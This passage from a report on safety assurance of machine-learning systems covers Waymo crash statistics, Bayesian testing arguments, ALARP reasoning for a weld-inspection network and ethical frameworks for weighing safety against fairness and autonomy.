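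In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. But 841 is an estimate, not a minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, about 696 injury crashes would be expected at the human rate, and the difference would shrink to about 513. That is still a reduction of 74%, so the main conclusion does not depend on the correction.

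#### An independent comparison

The best check on Waymo's own analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read hundreds of crash reports on automated vehicles up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

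Their method is subjective, and their human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not drive. But its weaknesses differ from those of Waymo's method, so the agreement between the two is reassuring. The smaller sample left some results uncertain. Three crashes with cyclists gave a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's later figures for cyclists are much more informative.

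About half the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty. This explains only part of the low injury rate, because airbags also deploy in empty cars and Waymo's airbag figures show a similar reduction.

Both studies compare Waymo with average human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. They are therefore better evidence of a positive risk balance than of meeting the "careful and competent driver" standard in British and European rules. Waymo says nobody has mileage figures for unimpaired, attentive drivers. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64% instead of 82%.

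#### Deaths and other gaps

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers on the same kinds of road have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so over 50 million miles they would average 1.1 and have about a one in three chance of having none.

By June 2026 the expected number had risen to about six. Waymo still does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. Understanding AI describes one fatal crash, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and fell into the path of another car. If that were the only one, the 95% upper bound would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate, but a second would raise the bound to 2.3, above the human rate.

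The choice of human rate for comparison matters just as much. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways, while the rate of 2.2 counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on city streets. Measured against the 1.09 rate, a fleet with one fatal crash would need 435 million miles.

The comparison leaves out some harm because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its own car, to match the way police records count vehicles. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. This crash would be left out even if the comparison included freeways. Smart Cities Dive also mentions Waymo cars that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and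 got in the way of emergency vehicles, which the comparison would miss if no crash resulted.

The cities in the comparison have little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' association also wants claims data on the causes of crashes and the cost of repairs before its members price automated miles differently.

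The public cannot make the comparison for other companies, because a crash rate requires both crash data and mileage, and one is missing. Teoh and colleagues had crash reports from Cruise, a former competitor, but no mileage. Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

### How prior evidence reduces the testing needed

Engineers usually know something about a system before the first trial. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with test results, but it normally requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, requires only one or two beliefs that the engineers can defend, and uses the worst case for everything they leave unspecified.

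Suppose design analysis and simulation justify 90% confidence that the shuttle fails to stop at most 1 time in a million, while the target is 1 in 100,000. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above the target. After n clean trials:

odds that the shuttle meets the target = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(n × (0.00001 − 0.000001))

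For 95% confidence, the odds must be 19 to 1. The town's 90% prior confidence already gives odds of 9 to 1, so the trials only have to roughly double them. That takes about 83,000 failure-free trials, instead of the 300,000 needed under the simple bound. With 80% prior confidence, the town would need about 173,000. With 50%, it would need 327,000, more than under the simple bound, because of the method's very pessimistic assumptions about the other 50%.

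An engineer who starts with 95% confidence needs no trials. The conclusion can therefore depend mostly on the prior, and the safety case has to defend the prior as carefully as the test results. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had earlier used Bayesian methods to improve on calculations like Kalra and Paddock's, but did not explain where the prior knowledge should come from. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a later paper by Zhao's group, tries to obtain that knowledge from tests of the learned component.

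Simulation is another possible source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the ways people already die on the roads, but it may miss new ones. Reconstructed human crashes are unlikely to test for what happened in San Francisco in 2023, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

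### Weighting results by how the system is used

Testers often want to spend more time on rare, difficult conditions than the system will. This breaks the assumption that trials occur as in real use, but they can correct for it:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of use × failure rate) over all kinds of input

Suppose the shuttle's developers run half their million trials in snow. It fails 50 times in the 500,000 snowy trials (100 in a million) and twice in the other 500,000 (4 in a million), or 52 in a million overall. In a town where 1% of approaches happen in snow, the estimated failure rate in use is about 5 in a million (0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 100).

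Zhao and colleagues apply this idea in much finer detail to image classifiers. They call the pattern of use the operational profile and estimate it from data collected in operation. They divide the possible images into small cells. In the real image collections they cite, pictures of different things are always some minimum distance apart in pixel values, so a cell can be small enough that every image in it has the same right answer. For each cell, they estimate what share of slightly altered images the network gets wrong, multiply this by the cell's probability in use, and add up the results.

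One labelled picture provides evidence about its whole neighbourhood. Testers can also count only dangerous errors, such as taking a red light for green, and ignore those that merely cause delay. But a camera image has so many pixels that nobody can test every cell. The estimate is also only as accurate as the operational profile. If the data come from a mild winter, the method will give snow too little weight.

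### What retraining does to the count

Suppose the shuttle fails once after 250,000 clean trials. The engineers add pictures of the failure to the training data and retrain the network. This probably improves it, but the retrained network is a different one that has not been through any trials, and its outputs may have changed even for images unrelated to the failure. On the strictest view, the count returns to zero after each retraining, so a developer who retrains every month will never reach 300,000.

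Waymo avoids this problem by pooling the miles from all its software versions, because smaller samples would make the results less certain. The pooled figures therefore describe a series of systems rather than the one on the road today. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it replaced its software monthly, human drivers covering the same distance as one version would be involved in only about 0.4 fatal crashes, so nobody could measure a single version's fatal crash rate.

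Waymo answers that it evaluates each new version before release, and that the road record shows whether this process works. The argument is reasonable as long as new versions resemble old ones. Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction, similar to the 64% and 55% in earlier studies, which supports the argument to some extent. They also warn that the result may not apply to cities where Waymo hasn't driven.

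For a component that classifies recorded images, a developer can make a more exact argument. A new network can fail only where the old one also failed, or where the old one was right and the new one is wrong. So:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the new network is wrong and the old one right

Suppose the old network had no failures in 300,000 trials, which puts its failure rate below 10 in a million. The developers run both networks on a million fresh recordings and find 50 on which the networks disagree. Specialists check only those 50 and find that the new network is right every time. The rate at which the networks disagree and the new one is wrong is then below 3 in a million. Adding the two bounds puts the new network's failure rate below 13 in a million, with at least 90% confidence, since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

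This saves a lot of labelling, because nobody has to examine the 999,950 recordings on which the networks agree. It works less well for a whole vehicle, because if the new software brakes earlier, the traffic reacts differently and the old recordings no longer show what would have happened next.

Evidence about unchanged parts can also carry over. If a separate monitor applies the brakes whenever radar detects an obstacle, the monitor's record still counts after the camera network is retrained, although the engineers must check that the new network doesn't make the car rely on the monitor in unfamiliar situations. A general belief that the new version is no worse than the old one provides weaker support. If the town is 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the new one is at least as good, it can count on only 85% confidence in the new one.

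### How much confidence to demand

Proportionality suggests demanding more confidence where failure would do more harm. For a target of 1 in 100,000, extra confidence costs less than one might expect:

| Confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230,000 | 389,000 |
| 95% | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 99% | 461,000 | 664,000 |
| 99.99% | 921,000 | 1,176,000 |

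Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% takes about three times as many failure-free trials, while making the target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The proposed confidence levels are largely conventions. Kalra and Paddock used 95%, as Waymo does. An annex to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the failure-free experience needed at both 95% and 99%. Kläs and colleagues chose 99.99% for their stop-sign example. Hawkins and Kelly's scale, which runs from critical to low, ties the permitted doubt to the harm, but uses words instead of percentages.

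A sensible rule would be to accept 90% or 95% confidence where a failure causes minor, reversible harm, and to require at least 99% where it could kill or seriously injure someone. But the higher figure adds little assurance if the assumptions behind it are doubtful. A shuttle that failed at twice the target rate would have only a 0.25% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, so chance alone is unlikely to hide a large error, but trials that left out snow could hide a failure rate a hundred times the target. Where lives are at stake, the extra effort should therefore go first into an independent check that the trials match real use, and then into more trials.

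Some claims should be refused however many tests the system has passed. IEC 61226, a standard for nuclear power stations, suggests that an operator should claim no fewer than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single system that contains software. An operator who needs a lower figure has to add a second system of a different kind and show that the two are unlikely to fail together.

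## Deciding whether a learned component needs more work

A developer whose network has passed its tests could still collect more images, train another model or run further tests. British law lets the developer stop only when the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring. Engineers can usually estimate both the cost and the benefit of a guard rail or a shutdown valve, but for a measure that improves a learned component, they often know only the cost.

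### The shortage of good practice

Most safety decisions don't need this calculation because relevant good practice settles them. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when applied appropriately to a relevant case. HSE recognises a practice only if it has a clear scope and takes account of cost, feasibility and the risk that remains. The practice should also rely, as far as possible, on removing hazards or on physical engineering rather than on procedures and protective equipment.

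Learned components have few such standards. In 2023 ONR reported limited established good practice for regulating AI in the nuclear industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) still found few examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions. It describes workshops in which regulators and nuclear companies drafted mock safety arguments for two uses of machine learning, one of them reading X-ray images of welds. The participants found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, but the results are not a formal regulatory position, so they don't give operators a recognised standard to follow. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27 and hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel.

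Industry is already using AI ahead of the guidance. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI, including inspection and the control of machinery, from 14 sectors. However, widespread use does not amount to good practice, and their survey respondents varied greatly in how much they knew about assuring AI.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl. They found that the few available standards were generally unproven. A developer could comply with all of them and still doubt whether they covered what was needed. The later ISO/PAS 8800 still leaves developers to justify their own error rates.

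Without good practice to rely on, an operator has to compare the options in more detail. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* summarises the task as asking what more could be done and why it should not be done. ONR expects the comparison to begin with the safest option.

### An open-ended list of improvements

The list of things that could still be done to improve a neural network has no natural end. Bloomfield and colleagues mention combining several networks, adding layers, having the component monitor itself, checking the software libraries and testing more. When HSE inspects major hazard sites, it treats the risk as ALARP if neither its inspectors nor the operator can identify another measure that seems reasonable at first sight. That rule may work for a chemical tank, but it is hard to meet for a neural network because someone can always suggest using more images.

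Bloomfield and colleagues say that developers need to understand how much risk each measure on this list would remove in order to choose between them. Suppose the developers of an automated shuttle consider buying 10,000 more images of pedestrians in fog. The images might halve the number of pedestrians the shuttle fails to detect in fog, make no difference, or make the network worse on clear days. The developers will find out only after buying the images and retraining the network.

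They can get some idea beforehand of whether more foggy images would help by training one network on half of their existing ones and another on all of them. If the second network is barely better, more images of the same kind will probably not help much. But they can learn little from this experiment about the effect of a different kind of data or a new design. An improvement can also slow the system down. For example, a combination of five networks may make fewer mistakes but respond too slowly for the shuttle to brake in time.

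A developer cannot stop improving a component just because the benefit of further work is unknown, since the burden of proof is on whoever refuses a measure. If nobody can identify a practicable improvement to the component, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a monitor, giving human operators more control or starting with limited use. If the developer still cannot show that the risk is tolerable and ALARP, they advise considering not using the system.

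### Inspecting welds with a neural network

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) works through the comparison numerically for a network that reads X-ray images of welds. A flaw in a weld can grow until a pipe leaks or a pressure vessel bursts. The network classifies each image as showing a sound weld, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach through the whole joint).

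They define model risk as the expected impact of using a model:

model risk = sum of Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × impact(s, o) over all states s and outputs o

Here s is the true state of the weld and o is the network's answer. The impact depends on what people do with the answer, so a network that everyone ignores has no model risk. In the example, the impact is a cost in pounds, and the analysis compares three ways of working:

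- In manual inspection, a person examines every image for £350 and, by assumption, never makes a mistake.
- In automated inspection, the operator repairs whatever defects the network reports. If the repair crew finds a different defect, the operator pays for both repairs.
- In hybrid inspection, a person checks only the welds that the network classes as cracked or lacking penetration. The operator acts on the network's other answers directly.

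Repairs cost £1,000 for cracking, £500 for porosity and £3,000 for lack of penetration. About three failures in four are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost of a failure is therefore £97,500 (0.75 × 50,000 + 0.25 × 240,000). The analysis assigns this full cost to an unrepaired lack of penetration, half of it to a missed crack and a tenth to missed porosity.

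Di Francesco and colleagues tested the network on 246 images and used the results to estimate how often it gives each answer. The last three columns show the expected cost per weld:

| True state | Test images | Classed as sound | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | 64 | 2 | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | 45 | 7 | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
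| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The published porosity costs do not match the published counts, which give about £2,150 for automated inspection and £2,030 for hybrid inspection. The costs would match if 30 porosity images had been classified correctly, rather than the 37 reported. Manual inspection is the cheapest for these welds with either count.

Hybrid inspection is the cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection for all three defects, so the best method for a whole batch depends on how many of its welds are sound. Suppose cracking is the only defect. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid saves £306.18 on each sound weld and costs £2,090.96 more on each cracked one. If p is the share of sound welds, the hybrid wins when:

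306.18 × p > 2,090.96 × (1 − p)

This gives p > 2,090.96 ÷ 2,397.14, or 87.2%. Di Francesco and colleagues put the threshold at about 84.5% when there are equal numbers of the three defects.

### How much the assumptions contribute

The network correctly classified all 60 welds with lack of penetration. If it always did so, automated inspection would cost £3,000 for each of these welds, the price of the repair, compared with £3,350 for manual inspection. The expected cost of automated inspection is £4,502 because of the prior, which is what Di Francesco and colleagues assumed about the network before they saw any results.

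The prior treats the four possible answers as equally likely for each kind of weld, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary test image for each answer. A result of 60 correct out of 60 therefore becomes 61 out of 64, with a 1 in 64 chance that the network passes the weld as sound. A failure costs £97,500, so this chance contributes about £1,520, a third of the total.

The estimate should allow for some misses, because 60 trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5% by the 3/n rule. How much to allow is a matter of judgement. With half an imaginary image for each answer, another common choice, the cost of automated inspection falls to about £3,770. With a tenth of an image it falls to about £3,160, and automated inspection becomes cheaper than manual. Sixty images are too few to establish which method is cheaper on these welds, so the choice of prior can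 determine the result.

The failure costs are assumptions too. The average rupture costs £240,000, about a tenth of the £2,467,000 that Britain's railways use as the value of preventing one death. This could be reasonable for ruptures that rarely kill anyone, but an operator whose staff work beside the vessel would need a higher figure. Di Francesco and colleagues say their method works equally well with other cost models and with realistic error rates for inspectors.

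They also mapped which parts of one correctly classified image most influenced the network's answer. The map highlighted the dark line where weld metal was missing, which is also what an inspector would look for. This is some reason to trust the network, but it isn't part of the cost calculation.

### What more testing is worth

Testing costs money as well, and Di Francesco and colleagues use value of information to decide how much of it to buy:

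value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice with the new evidence

New evidence has value only if it might change the choice. For welds with lack of penetration, the best choice on present evidence is manual inspection. Using the network alone would be cheaper if it passed fewer than about 1 in 290 of these welds as sound. Given the prior and the 60 correct answers, the chance that it is that reliable is roughly one in five. Knowing its reliability exactly would therefore probably not change the choice, and if it did, the saving would be at most £350 per weld.

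Di Francesco and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 such welds. Real tests are worth less because they leave some uncertainty, so an operator quoted £6,000 for further testing should decline. The £5,107 seems to include the benefit of knowing the cost of a failure as well as the network's reliability. With the failure cost fixed at its average, the same calculation gives about £3,300, so a £4,000 test would not be worth buying either.

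They expect no benefit from further testing on sound welds. The network does make mistakes on these welds, but they don't expect better knowledge of its error rate to change the choice of method. They conclude that an operator should test where the result could change a decision, which is not necessarily where the uncertainty is greatest. This is a better approach to proportionate testing than running the same number of tests on everything.

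It is harder to apply to a real batch, because the operator doesn't know which 100 welds lack penetration until somebody inspects them. The operator has to choose one method for the whole batch, so information is most valuable when the share of sound welds is close to a threshold such as 87.2%.

The calculation also gives no value to finding unexpected problems. For example, lack of fusion, where the weld metal has not bonded to the steel, is never acceptable in pressure vessels, but it is not one of the network's four classes. A test on welds with this defect could reveal a serious danger, but the calculation would value the test at zero.

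### Whether the stopping point is ALARP

Di Francesco and colleagues suggest that model risk has reached ALARP once further verification costs more than the benefit it brings. Their example shows why this does not follow. For welds with lack of penetration, the best choice before any further testing is an inspector who is assumed to miss nothing. Testing could pay for itself only if the results led the operator to replace that inspector with the network. The £5,107 is therefore the value of a possible saving on inspection, not of any improvement in weld safety.

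Deciding whether to improve the network takes a separate calculation. In a batch of 1,000 welds, 100 of them cracked, the network would be expected to pass 4.4 of the cracked welds as sound under hybrid inspection, at a cost of £48,750 each. Halving that number would be worth about £107,000. If the operator may refuse a measure only when it costs more than twice its benefit, it would have to pay up to about £215,000 for retraining that was certain to halve the misses. If the retraining had a one in four chance of success, the limit would be about £54,000. But nobody knows that chance, which is the difficulty Bloomfield and colleagues identified.

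#### No disproportion factor

The method chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, so it counts a pound of safety benefit the same as a pound spent on inspection. A disproportion factor of 2 would double the weight of the safety benefit, which here has the same effect as doubling the failure cost. The expected cost of hybrid inspection for a cracked weld would rise by £2,151, and hybrid inspection would be chosen only if more than about 93% of the welds were sound, instead of 87.2%. With a factor of 10, the threshold would be almost 99%.

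For the batch of 1,000 welds, the method recommends the hybrid because it is about £66,000 cheaper overall than manual inspection. Manual inspection costs about £282,000 more than the hybrid in inspection and repairs but avoids £215,000 in expected failure costs, a ratio of 1.3. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject manual inspection, but the gross disproportion test with a factor of 2 would require it.

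#### No limit on the risk to one person

Di Francesco and colleagues tell operators to compile evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable, but their calculation contains no limit that would show this. Suppose each missed crack gives the worker beside a pressure vessel a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed each year for 25 years. The railway value for preventing a death puts this risk at about £31,000, less than the £48,750 the calculation charges for a missed crack. If one vessel has four missed cracks, the worker's risk is 1 in 500 a year, twice the British limit for workers, but the hybrid method would still have the lowest expected cost.

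#### Cheaper but less protective

HSE allows a departure from good practice only if the alternative leaves no more risk. That condition applies here because inspection by a qualified person is established practice, even if the network is new. If inspectors really were perfect, neither the automated nor the hybrid method could meet the condition, however much it saved.

Di Francesco and colleagues compared the network with perfect inspectors because that was the most demanding comparison, though they acknowledge it is unrealistic. Real inspectors get tired and disagree with one another. If they missed more than about 4% of cracks, automated inspection would have a lower expected cost than manual inspection even for cracked welds. An operator who wants to replace inspectors therefore needs to measure how many defects the inspectors miss, which could be more useful than testing the network further.

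The analysis also leaves out a safer option, in which a person reads every image and looks again whenever the network flags a defect the person did not see. Suppose inspectors miss 2 of the 100 cracked welds in the batch. If the network's mistakes are independent of theirs, it would flag an expected 1.9 of those 2, avoiding about £93,000 in expected failure costs. It would also raise false alarms on about 89 sound welds, which would cost £31,000 to check again. Unless the network itself were very expensive, the operator would have to add it as a second reader. The person and the network may well both miss faint cracks, but even if the network caught only one of the two missed cracks, it would save £48,750, which is more than the extra checks would cost.

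## Weighing safety against fairness, privacy and autonomy

An expected cost combines the harm to everyone and does not show who suffers it. Suppose a city of a million people must choose between two versions of the software for its automated shuttles. Design A would cause 2 deaths a year, spread evenly over the population. Design B would cause only 1.6, but half of them would be among the city's 20,000 wheelchair users:

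| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year in the whole city | 2 | 1.6 |
| Deaths a year among wheelchair users | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Yearly risk to each wheelchair user | 2 in a million | 40 in a million |
| Yearly risk to everyone else | 2 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

B reduces the total by a fifth and cuts most people's risk by more than half. But under B, a wheelchair user's risk is 20 times what it would be under A and about 49 times anyone else's.

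Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Suppose the developers test both designs on 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in wheelchairs. A misses 100 pedestrians, 2 of them in wheelchairs, while B misses 80, 40 of them in wheelchairs. B has the higher overall detection rate, 99.2% compared with 99.0%, but it misses one wheelchair user in five. Habli and colleagues warn that even the law's lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to identify the people a system treats unfairly. They describe a method that scores each image by how common its features are, because networks tend to misclassify unusual images. Developers can then work out what the unusual images have in common and collect more like them.

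The usual acceptance criteria give different results for B. It is within the British limit of 100 in a million for a member of the public, and it passes GAMAB, which compares overall risk, if A is the reference system. But it fails minimum endogenous mortality, which limits the risk that a new system may add for any one person. That limit is 10 in a million a year in EN 50126, or about 2.5 in a million with recent German death rates, and B exceeds both. None of these criteria compares one group's risk with another's.

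### Totals, rights and fair exchange

On an aggregate view, B is better because it prevents 0.4 deaths a year. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes this as the dominant approach in risk analysis, in which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, whoever receives them. The argument for this approach is strong when there are many accidents. If 100 such cities chose B, about 160 people would die each year instead of 200, and the 160 already includes the wheelchair users who would be killed.

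Hansson objects that this approach ignores the differences between persons. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairer, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairer means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but a rational manager might still refuse to impose such a high risk on one person. The example is less decisive for the shuttles, since a risk of 40 in a million is far lower than the repairer's.

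The city could still compare total deaths but give extra weight to deaths in the group at higher risk. If each death among wheelchair users counts as w deaths, the weighted total is 1.96 + 0.04w for A and 0.8 + 0.8w for B, so A is better if w is more than about 1.5. Disproportion factors that rise with individual risk are a precedent for such a weight, but the city would have to justify the weight it chose.

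A rights-based view starts from each person's claim not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, this claim forbids both designs and all driving. The obvious remedy is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. A threshold of 10 in a million would allow only A, while 100 in a million would allow both. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights has no principled way to choose such a threshold. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder finds that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only philosophical sketches.

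Hansson's own proposal keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but allows exceptions. One possible exception is that a person may be exposed to a risk only if they get a greater benefit in return. This is too strict because it would forbid other people's driving, which endangers me and mostly does me no good. But if everyone may drive, I get to drive in return for the risk. Hansson extends the exchange to different kinds of risk and benefit, so that I may bear the risk of living near one factory and benefit from the products of another. A society could satisfy this rule even if its lower class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than without any society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, under which a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed to it.

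On this criterion, B is unacceptable as it stands. If the shuttles cannot carry wheelchairs, wheelchair users bear an increased risk and get little or nothing for it. If the shuttles can carry them, they may well benefit from the service, but everyone else gets the same transport and a lower risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can also require such a system to eliminate or compensate for social inequalities caused by disability, whereas B adds to them. The city might try to compensate wheelchair users in other ways, for instance by rebuilding dangerous crossings. Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and it does not specify how much compensation is enough.

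The city should also look for a third design before choosing. Suppose better training data would cut B's risk to wheelchair users from 40 to 5 in a million. That would prevent 0.7 deaths a year, worth about £1.7 million at the railway value. With a disproportion factor of 3, the city could refuse the improvement only if it cost more than £5.2 million a year. The improved design would cause 0.9 deaths a year, fewer than half as many as A. Wheelchair users would still face six times everyone else's risk, so the question of fairness would remain, but their extra risk would be much smaller than under B.

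### An ethical argument above the safety argument

A conventional safety case has no obvious place for this discussion. Habli and colleagues provide one in their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. Its top claim is that the use of the AI system is ethically acceptable. This claim rests on one or more safety arguments about whole systems, such as the shuttle with its brakes, sensors and remote operators. Those arguments rest on others about the AI models inside, with one template for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models. The single-purpose template is based on AMLAS, so evidence about a pedestrian detector supports a claim about the shuttle's hazards, which in turn supports the claim that using the shuttle is ethically acceptable.

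Habli and colleagues place the judgement of proportionality in the part of the ethical argument that deals with justice, because this judgement usually depends on weighing risks against benefits. Engineers can establish that a wheelchair user's risk is 40 in a million, but they cannot tell from this figure alone whether it is proportionate. Similarly, whether it is enough to reduce a sepsis model's sudden dose changes to 8% of patients depends partly on how much the model helps those patients.

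Top-level ethical decisions must also lead to engineering requirements, or the safety case won't change. If the city decides that no group's risk may exceed 5 in a million, the engineers need a separate target for how often the shuttle fails to detect wheelchair users, and enough test data to check it.

Safety and other values often support each other. Habli and colleagues point out that effective oversight requires respect for human autonomy. A doctor who does not feel free to disagree with a machine is a poor safeguard against its mistakes. But values can also conflict, as in their example of a robot that helps people with limited mobility to dress at home. The robot has to monitor a person who is partly undressed, and a remote support team can check that it is working properly. More monitoring may make the robot safer, but it also intrudes more on privacy.

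For such cases they suggest a method called SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Specialists and users turn general values into precise rules, and software checks the rules for conflicts. One rule might require the robot to close the curtains whenever the user is undressed, and another might require it to obey the user's instructions about the curtains. The software can detect that these rules conflict when an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority.

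### The robo-taxi case

The ethical part of the BIG argument comes from PRAISE, a template for "principles-based ethics assurance" set out in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023). PRAISE adapts four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect autonomy and be just. Transparency has a supporting role, because people need accurate and understandable information to judge the other claims.

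Under PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The objection has to be reasonable because anyone can object to anything. A reasonable objector looks for a conclusion that others with the same aim could also accept, rather than simply seeking a personal advantage. The worked example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide.

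#### Benefits

The developers begin by listing who gains. Passengers get convenient and perhaps cheaper travel, residents may get cleaner air and safer streets, and the companies involved make money. For each benefit, the developers must identify its type, its likelihood and how much it matters to the group that receives it. For example, they need to measure air quality and ask passengers how much they value convenience. They then have to keep checking that the benefits continue, because benefits that never arrive can't justify the risk.

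#### Harms

They next make a similar list of harms, much wider than the one in a traditional safety case. It includes collisions, but also anxiety, cameras that film passers-by, a detector that works less well for some kinds of people, and exploitation in the supply chain. The result is a table of the risks that remain for each group after the developers have done what they can. Developers can use established methods for physical injury, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how to measure invasions of privacy or psychological harm, and whether there should be a tolerable level of either.

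#### Constraints on autonomy

The third list covers people in direct contact with the taxis, including passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. The taxis should not manipulate or mislead them, and should respond to what they would consider important. A lone passenger at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People should also be able to give informed consent or opt out. It is impossible to offer this to every pedestrian near a station, so Porter and colleagues would let trustworthy regulators consent on their behalf, which raises the question of who is entitled to do so.

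Finally, people need some physical control, such as a way to stop a taxi that malfunctions. But handing the controls to a passenger in an emergency may be dangerous, and the passenger may be blamed for a crash that nobody could have avoided in the time available. Porter and colleagues suggest it may be better for the taxi to stop safely first.

The three lists then come together. A simplified version might look like this:

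| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenience, lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little control over the route or fellow passengers |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air, possibly safer streets | Injury, filming, biased detection | No individual choice about the service |
| Human taxi drivers | None identified | Loss of work | Must share the road with the taxis |
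| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational loss | Not considered |

#### The justice argument

The developers first look for unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson's work on ethical risk analysis. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. PRAISE replaces the category of decision-makers with one for people whose autonomy the system limits. This is a loss in one respect, because it may matter a great deal whether the company that profits from a risk also decides to impose it.

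Under PRAISE, no group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that gets only a minimal benefit must receive compensation. A system also must not unduly limit the autonomy of anyone it puts at risk. In the table, the human taxi drivers bear risk without any benefit, so the city would have to offer them something, such as retraining or other work. If the developers cannot remove an unacceptable combination, Porter and colleagues assume that deploying the system would be wrong.

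The next check is whether the service would entrench inequalities. A taxi with a high step would give most people a new way to travel, but wheelchair users could not board it. If the service displaced cheaper transport, residents on low incomes might have to go further to find a ride they could afford. These problems need a separate check because they can remain even when every group that bears risk also benefits.

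Specialists and the affected groups, or their trusted representatives, then discuss any conflicts that remain. Porter and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The participants compare their judgements about the case with general ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. In the robo-taxi example, they might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. They might also ask for guarantees of privacy, changes to the streets for vulnerable pedestrians and help for the taxi drivers. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should be present so that the richest participants don't dominate.

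For the shuttles, this procedure excludes B if wheelchair users cannot ride. If they can, B must still pass the check on inequality, and a risk 49 times as high as everyone else's is very hard to defend. The improved design is more likely to pass, provided that wheelchair users take part in the discussion and the city can show them why it could not reduce their risk further.

### A telephone assistant in the health service

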